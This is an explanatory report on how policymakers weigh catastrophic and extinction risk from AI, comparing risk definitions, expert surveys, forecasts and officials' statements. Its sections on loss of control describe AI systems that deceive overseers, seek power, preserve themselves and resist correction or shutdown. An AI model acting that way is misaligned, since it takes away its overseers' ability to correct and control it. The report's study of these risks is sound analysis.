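# How policymakers weigh catastrophic and extinction risk from AI

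## What exactly are policymakers being asked to weigh?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems will cause, or help people cause, harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or enormous economic loss. Some of the researchers who built the field think the harm could include human extinction. The worry is older than the technology, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces it to founding figures of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener.

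The best-known modern warning about extinction from AI is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It calls for making that risk "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre announced the statement on 30 May 2023 in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award for computing, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A few officeholders also signed, including the US congressman Ted Lieu and Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang.

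An official could agree with that sentence and still have nothing to act on, because it contains no probability, no date and no measure that would help. Governments met at Bletchley Park in England that November and asked for a shared scientific assessment. The report by Bengio and colleagues is the second edition of that assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to it, over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and it recommends no policy by design.

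### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

People in this debate often use three terms interchangeably. Catastrophic risk usually means the chance of very large-scale harm that humanity would survive. Extinction risk is the chance that all or nearly all humans die. Existential risk includes extinction and any equally permanent loss. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in Rose Hadshar's account of AI forecasts, defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential".

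Humanity could survive an existential catastrophe. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that AI systems nobody can bring back under control could leave humanity completely marginalised, with that condition locked in indefinitely. Somebody who expects that future would report a high existential risk and an extinction risk near zero. This is one reason to be careful with "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People define it differently, so two people with the same p(doom) may fear different events.

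### How AI might cause a disaster

The most familiar route is misuse. AI systems can give instructions for making pathogens and toxins, and can help a novice work out why a laboratory procedure failed. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, o3, an OpenAI model since superseded, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Whether that help would be enough is disputed, since an attacker would still have to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. For cyberattacks, the uncertainty is whether attackers or defenders gain more, which Bengio and colleagues leave open. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help attackers exploit them and defenders patch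 them.

Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It can happen without a malicious person. According to Bengio and colleagues, three conditions must all hold. The systems must have the abilities to undermine human control, such as deceiving their overseers and acting alone over long periods. They must also tend to use those abilities harmfully, and people must have deployed them where they have enough access to do damage.

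A system could have such a tendency without anyone wanting it, partly because developers train AI models on examples and cannot fully predict what the models will learn. Researchers once trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is harmless in a game, but a far more capable system with a similarly mistaken goal is a concern because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "power-seeking" for a system that acquires resources, preserves itself and resists correction as means to some other end.

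People can also lose control passively, by handing over decisions because the systems are good at making them, or because competitors have done so, until nobody can follow the decisions well enough to intervene. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both this and active resistance by AI systems as loss of control. Uuk and colleagues exclude the passive form from their review, and Bengio and colleagues set it aside in their chapter, so an official who relies on either source will miss it. Experts also disagree sharply about the active form. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

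The remaining route is concentration of power. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as AI-driven accumulation of power and resources by those who own or can use the strongest systems. They report an argument that this might be hard to undo. Governments and companies currently depend on human labour, thought and consent, which gives ordinary people leverage because workers can strike, customers can leave and citizens can vote. That leverage may weaken as AI substitutes for people. This could count as a disaster even if nobody died, so it fits poorly with any definition based on the number of deaths.

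The routes also differ in how many deaths they could plausibly cause. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose arguments Hadshar summarises, named bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as ways AI might kill vast numbers of people. The sceptics among them answered that millions of people live very remotely, and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. That objection applies to extinction but does little to answer a worry about a hundred million deaths.

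### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

California's legislators drew the lowest line in common use. Their Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, usually called SB 53, deals with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has the full definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

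- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act such as murder, assault, extortion or theft, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
- evasion of its developer's or user's control.

The threshold of 50 people is a policy choice. It was more than 100 in an earlier draft, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and is more than 50 in a later Assembly analysis.

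Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. They classed harm as catastrophic if it involved more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as global democratic collapse.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament set a still higher threshold, defining a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that nothing in recorded history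 would meet this definition, because the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades.

| Definition | People | Money | Other harm that counts | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | None | A single incident |
| Delphi study, catastrophic harm | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion lost | Civilisation-scale intangible harm | 2025–2030 |
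| Tournament, catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dead, about 800 million | None | None | Deaths within five years |
| Tournament, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | None | None | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 |

All the catastrophe definitions in the table set a minimum level of harm but no maximum. Extinction would meet all of them, so a published estimate of "catastrophic risk" may already include some extinction risk.

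Suppose three officials each hear of "a 10% risk of catastrophe", each under a different one of these definitions. Expected value allows the three claims to be compared by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In the simplest case, there is a 10% chance that deaths just reach the definition's threshold and a 90% chance that nobody dies. The expected number of deaths is then 5 under SB 53, 100,000 under the Delphi definition and 80 million under the tournament's, which is 16 million times the SB 53 figure.

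The figures are even less comparable than that, because financial losses alone can meet two of the definitions. SB 53's threshold is $1 billion or 50 casualties, which equates to $20 million per casualty. The Delphi scale uses $100 billion or a million deaths, which equates to $100,000 per death. The Delphi study's financial test is therefore far easier to meet than its test in lives. A cyberattack that cost $101 billion and killed nobody would count, so a minister would be wrong to read one of the study's percentages as the chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

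The same people give different estimates depending on which event they are asked about. The tournament's AI experts gave a median probability of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 3% for extinction.

A low threshold for what counts as a catastrophe makes sense in a statute meant to make companies look for dangers early, while researchers who want to isolate threats to the human species have good reason to set a high one. It is a mistake to quote a percentage from one setting in the other without its definition.

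### What kind of number is it?

Most risk figures that regulators see start from counts of past events. If 40 in every million people died in road crashes last year, then 40 in a million is a fair first guess for next year. No one can do this for an AI catastrophe, since there are no past cases to count. The published figures are subjective probabilities, which are measures of how strongly someone believes something. Saeri and colleagues write that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

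A belief about probability can still be accurate or inaccurate. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred different events, about ten should happen, and anyone can compare the forecasts with the outcomes. Superforecasters earned that name by doing well on questions of this kind. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested like this, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

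Officials also receive verdicts that can be mistaken for probabilities. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception and self-replication, that might let an AI system escape control. For each study, they asked whether the test measured what it was meant to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that evidence for the risk exists but has serious weaknesses. The main weakness is that no study did well on whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. They attach no probability to this verdict, though a busy reader may take it to mean "unlikely". The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and newer models have since overtaken them.

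### What precautions does the number assume?

Estimates of AI risk depend on what precautions are taken, so a figure is incomplete unless it states which precautions it assumes. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel for each probability twice, first assuming that companies and governments add no new AI-specific measures, then assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The panel's average probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 was 21.5% under the first assumption and 12% under the second.

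The gap between those two figures matters more than either figure alone to someone deciding whether to pay for precautions. The gap is rough because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the efforts short, and they concede that different experts may have pictured different policies.

A forecast that doesn't separate the risk with regulation from the risk without it still depends on an assumption about regulation. Some tournament forecasters argued for a low probability because they expected governments to regulate AI successfully. Their estimate may be reasonable, but if an official uses it to justify leaving AI unregulated, one of the reasons for the low estimate no longer holds.

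Risk estimates also depend on assumptions about the technology. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% if artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can cheaply replace human labour) arrives by 2070. The same group's estimate without that condition was 0.225%.

### Who decides, and what can they decide?

Policymakers have different powers. Legislators write definitions and duties into law, as California's did. Ministers set budgets and priorities and negotiate with other governments, usually relying on advisers who have read the technical work. Regulators apply the rules and often have to judge evidence that the legislators never saw. In the European Union, a code of practice lists loss of control among four systemic risks that AI developers must assess, and the EU's AI Office has to decide how much attention it deserves.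 Security officials hold information the others may lack. Bengio and colleagues note that data on biological and chemical risks is often classified, particularly when it concerns states' use of AI.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the act covers. This requirement doesn't include the act's threshold for a catastrophe, so legislators will have to judge for themselves whether 50 people is the right number.

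Policymakers' options range from mild to drastic. The mildest is to fund government experts and test facilities, which Uuk and colleagues favour while the evidence is weak. Governments can also require developers to test models for dangerous abilities and to publish or report the results. Such requirements can be narrow, as with SB 53, whose main requirements apply to about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

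Saeri and colleagues see a case for liability rules or compulsory insurance that would make developers pay for the harm they risk, because a developer that slows down to make a model safer bears the cost alone, while the benefit goes to everyone. A government could go further and forbid companies to train or release models above some level of capability until they have shown that the models are safe, or forbid it outright. Since AI-enabled weapons, cyberattacks and races between developers cross borders, some measures may work only if several countries agree to them.

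All these choices share a difficulty that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Officials may entrench measures that do no good if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. The dilemma is milder for decisions that can be reversed. A parliament can cut a testing budget the following year if the danger looks smaller than it feared, but it cannot recall a model after the developer has published its weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), because anyone may already have a copy.

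## What do the published risk estimates say, and how were they made?

Published estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something as bad, range from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Both extremes are individual views listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). When researchers have asked groups of AI experts or experienced forecasters about extinction or permanent disempowerment, the median answer has mostly been between 0.4% and 10%. Much of the variation comes from who answered, which event they had in mind and how far ahead they were looking.

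### What AI researchers answered

The best-known risk estimate, 5%, comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. It paid people to take part, and 2,778 did. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

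AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about extinction. Almost everyone also answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist one day and divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

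| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad", for example through extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

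The first three rows refer to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity were therefore wrong, because the estimate also includes disempowerment without extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and she sees some evidence that the share is low.

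The median also doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the most general question ran from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority of very high answers pulled it up. Officials could therefore accurately quote either 5%, the median, or 16%, the mean, from the same set of answers.

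The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 editions of the survey, although the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues also summarise surveys by other teams, which produced similar or slightly lower estimates. In 2019, 524 machine-learning researchers gave a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

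AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". The 2023 figures appear to be the latest it has published. Those respondents had seen GPT-4 but none of its successors.

### How much the wording matters

Those results contradict each other. Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Yet the researchers who answered about loss of control gave a median twice as high. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. But the answers differed less than the doubling suggests, because people answer in round numbers. A rise from 47% to 51% in the share who said 10% or more was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

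The format of the answer made more difference to the average. Respondents gave the worst outcome 9% on average when they divided 100% among five outcomes, but gave extinction or disempowerment 16.2% on average when asked about it directly. This is odd because the five-way question assumed very powerful AI would exist, which should raise the estimated risk, if anything.

The predicted dates varied by decades depending on how the question was worded. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every *task* by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why, and they accept that gaps like this are evidence against the accuracy of any single figure.

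The most extreme case comes from Karger and colleagues' survey of college graduates. Some of them first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who answered in the ordinary way. Grace replies that a researcher who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would type 0% or 1%, not 5%, and knows of no study that has repeated the result. The AI researchers who had thought most about the subject also gave somewhat higher figures than the rest, which counts against the worry that the answer format inflated the estimates. Still, none of these estimates is precise to two digits.

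### Who answered, and who stayed away?

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. The obvious concern is that worried researchers were more likely to reply.

AI Impacts has a good answer to the objection that people alarmed about AI were more likely to take its survey. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. The strongest evidence is that the median estimate was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part out of alarm.

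The opposite suspicion, that researchers who dismiss the risk skipped the survey, is harder to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will arrive. Almost any answer to the questions with that assumption could then support an alarming conclusion.

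Dietterich's point about assumptions is fair for the five-way question, but it doesn't apply to the three extinction questions, which don't make those assumptions and drew higher figures. His more damaging complaint is that AI Impacts did not ask respondents to justify their predictions, and he doubts that most of them analyzed the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, similarly complains that the survey raises extinction without specifying how it would happen.

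A tiny informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that about a tenth of non-respondents (about 1,700 people) might, like Dietterich, have stayed away because of their opinions. Grace thinks that estimate is too high. Even if it is right and all of those people would have answered zero, the median would still be 5%, assuming the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. But the margin isn't large. On the five-way question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so the median would drop below 5% if about one in six non-respondents would have answered near zero.

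Other distortions are smaller or push the estimates in the opposite direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did reply gave higher estimates. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, and guessed that busy senior people would ignore the invitation. Seniority made little difference to the answers, however. Critics also point to the survey's funders, who include Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with concern about existential risk. Grace answers that money for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any funder.

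The audience at a Harvard lecture in March 2026 illustrates how self-selection can affect survey results when nobody tries to limit it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the lecture. Before it, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%, three times the AI researchers' mean.

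Self-selection doesn't explain all of that gap. The organisers offered bands to choose from instead of a blank space, and told respondents to assume that AI companies go on "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The survey also took place more than two years later. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk allows a cleaner comparison, because the organisers copied it word for word. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed with it, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 70% of 1,001 US voters in a 2023 poll.

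The hour-long talk raised the audience's mean estimate by only about 6 percentage points, to 56.9%. It had the most effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The choice of whom to ask therefore affected the results much more than the talk did.

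A survey can end up with a skewed panel even without a provocative title. The respondents in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* are, roughly, "junior AI professionals who expect HLMI by 2040" (HLMI is high-level machine intelligence). Three-quarters of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, whereas 38% of AI Impacts' respondents put it at 10% or more.

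### Do practised forecasters give lower figures?

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts, 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risk, and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk as a whole.

The gap between the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% is well known, but the AI experts' median is imprecise because the group was small. Grace and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters, so the two intervals overlap slightly. The AI experts' 3% doesn't necessarily conflict with the 5% in AI Impacts' survey, because the tournament asked only about extinction by a set date, while AI Impacts' main question also included permanent disempowerment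 and had no deadline.

The tournament is now history. Its forecasters answered before ChatGPT existed, and nobody should quote their figures as a current view.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, has since set up a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that ask computer scientists, economists and other technologists, with the general public as a comparison, what AI will be able to do, who will adopt it and what will follow. In spring 2026 the institute asked when an AI model would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The median superforecaster's answer was 2028, and the public's was 2037.

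These are forecasts of ability rather than harm, so they don't update the 0.38%. But by 2026 the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, at least on this measure, which is evidence against the idea that they worry less because they expect slower progress.

### What does "more than 10% by 2030" include?

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues has a much more alarming headline result. Its panel answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. The panel estimated that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody takes new precautions. Even with sensible precautions, five stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. Forecasting tournaments had put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The panel's highest estimate, 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, is about sixty times the top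 of that range.

Most of this gap may come from the Delphi study's much looser definition of a catastrophe, which includes any loss of more than $100 billion. Environmental harm was one of the five risks that stayed above 10%, and inequality and unemployment was another. Neither would obviously kill a million people in five years, but either could plausibly cost $100 billion. All 24 risks, including loss of privacy, stayed above 5%.

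The threshold for a "catastrophe" is lower than it sounds. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot because some AI-related risks already cause more than that in damage each year. A risk that causes $10 billion in damage a year causes $50 billion over five years, so an expert who added up the losses over the whole period would expect a "catastrophe" if the annual damage doubled.

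Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks into one overall probability, because the risks are probably correlated and the panel never assessed them jointly. Such a calculation would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe if each risk had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent.

Self-selection could bias these estimates too. The team invited 826 experts, either directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 (20%) took part. The other participants came through an open self-nomination form and professional networks. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who study a danger may well think it larger than other experts do. The published figures are means, so a few very worried raters can pull them up.

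### Why do experts disagree so much?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements, rather than asking them for probabilities. The answers formed two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Experts in the second see advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

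If this is right, the spread from 0% to 70% comes at least partly from disagreement about whether AI systems can be switched off, and not only from noise around a shared estimate. A researcher who thinks an off switch will always work has little reason to give loss of control more than a very small probability, while one who thinks capable systems will resist the switch may give it a very high one.

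Field also found that the less concerned experts knew less about the safety literature. About 63% of respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals might all seek power. Among those who knew the field of "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

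Field infers that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the evidence is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The causation could also run the other way, with people reading about the danger because they already find it plausible. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported Field's work, and about 10% of the people Field emailed replied. Respondents each read a short passage about AI, and some of the passages argued that AI is dangerous. Their opinions hardly changed, which would be surprising if ignorance of the arguments were the main reason for scepticism.

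The two camps disagree less about what to do. Some 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### What did Hinton, Amodei, Hubinger and LeCun mean?

Newspapers mostly quote individuals' estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Of the four people whose figures come up most often, only Hubinger gives both a specific event and a deadline in that article.

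Axios reports Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction as 10–20%, without giving a time period. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives his estimate as 50%, citing a Wikipedia list of estimates for extinction through loss of control of superintelligent AI. A minister's briefing could cite either figure with a source.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Neither estimate has a date, and many outcomes short of extinction would fit both.

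Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is at the other end of the range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives his figure as below 0.01%, without specifying the event or the period. Field describes LeCun's view as effectively zero but cites a post that puts the figure at below 1%. Those two ceilings differ by a factor of a hundred, and so would the expected deaths calculated by multiplying each by eight billion lives.

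Some of the most informed people now decline to give a number. Older lists put the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46%. In September 2026, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). His warning is harder to tabulate than a percentage but more informative about timing than most percentages are.

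Averaging these figures makes no sense. The people on such lists are there because they have spoken publicly about the risk, so they are self-selected in much the same way as the Harvard audience.

### What happens when officials ask a chatbot?

Policymakers who ask a language model to estimate the risk will probably get an answer of about 10%. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' most general question, word for word. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. When asked to pick the most likely cause from four options, the models chose loss of control 88% of the time.

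These results should not be counted as 241 separate opinions, because the models have learned from much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys. Of their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the developers' later training, and so may convey a consensus that does not exist. More expensive models gave higher figures (from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive). Kauk mentions that capable models might contain some information about themselves, but the data cannot show this.

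### The estimates side by side

In the last column below, a range of answers shows how much respondents disagreed. A 95% interval shows only the uncertainty in estimating the group's median or mean from the sample, and is usually much narrower.

| Source | Date | Who was asked | Event | Horizon | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% | Middle 90% of answers: 0–70% |
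| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 661 AI researchers | The same, through inability to control AI | None | 10% | 51% gave 10% or more |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 655 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 41% gave 10% or more |
| Persuasion tournament | 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% | 95% interval: 0.49–10% |
| Persuasion tournament | 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% | 95% interval: 0.10–0.75% |
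| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | 34–163 experts per risk | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2030 | Mean of 21.5% | 95% interval: 16.9–26.4% |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 AI experts | None; agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated | None | No probability | 43% agreed |
| Kestin and Soares | March 2026 | 89 people at a lecture | Extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies go largely unimpeded | None | 40–60% before, 60–80% after | 57% gave 40% or more before, 65% after |
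| Kauk | November 2026 | 241 language models | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% | Middle 90% of answers: 3.5–15.8% |
| Hubinger, in Axios | September 2026 | One person | Human extinction | Ten years | Over 10% | Not applicable |
| Hinton, in Axios | Reported September 2026 | One person | Human extinction | Not stated | 10–20% | Not applicable |
| Amodei, in Axios | 2025 | One person | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% | Not applicable |
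| LeCun, in *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Listed 2025 | One person | Not stated | Not stated | Below 0.01% | Not applicable |

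## What have officials said about the risk?

In September 2026, President Donald Trump and several of his advisers dismissed the danger of extinction from AI. Most of them gave some kind of reason, but none of their reported statements discussed a probability. Critics often complain that officials downplay the risk without engaging with the estimates, but most of the officials who take the danger seriously don't discuss probabilities either.

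Officials' statements fall into four kinds:

- dismissal without an argument, such as "that won't happen";
- dismissal with an argument, whether or not the argument is good;
- acknowledgement of the danger without a number;
- engagement with a number, either the official's own or a published one.

Arguments for dismissing the danger aren't always about how likely it is. For example, fear of falling behind China may be a reason to accept a 10% chance of disaster, but it isn't a reason to think the chance is lower.

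### Trump's "hoax"

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. In a post on X, he accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" before 2030. The post passed 150 million views within days (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Evan Hubinger replied with his own estimate of over 10% within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton then told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not unreasonable" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Critics could therefore dispute a specific event, probability and deadline.

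On 10 September, reporters asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, and he answered, "No, I don't have any" (Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). He said his concern was losing to China, which would put the United States "in a very bad position", and that the American lead was about a year. Three days later, in Ireland, he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that were "bringing up things that won't happen" (quoted in Basu, *Washington's AI paralysis*, 2026).

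The best-known statements came on 14 September, when Trump published a series of posts on Truth Social, his own social network. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", and compared it to the investigation into his campaign's ties with Russia. Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026), a Reuters report, includes his arguments that the United States must not lose the race with China, that regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

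The first two are reasons to leave AI unregulated even if it is dangerous. Only the third is relevant to how likely a disaster is, because a president who reliably stopped companies from doing dangerous things would make one less likely. Trump wrote that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing "bad, or potentially bad, 'things'", but he did not say what the things were. That claim is in tension with the word "hoax", since it implies that there was something to stop.

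He held this position for at least another week. In a phone call to a technology conference, he said that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026). On 21 September he attributed the warnings to "the same people that said, 'We'll all be dead'" (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026). This can be read as an argument about track records. A poor record would be a fair reason to discount someone's forecast, but the argument would count against Hubinger or Hinton only if they were among the people who made that earlier prediction.

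### Did his advisers have better arguments?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's "AI czar" and still advises him, told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

The weaker argument is that somebody manufactured the alarm. Sacks had spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Basu reports that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Vice President JD Vance questioned the companies' motives too.

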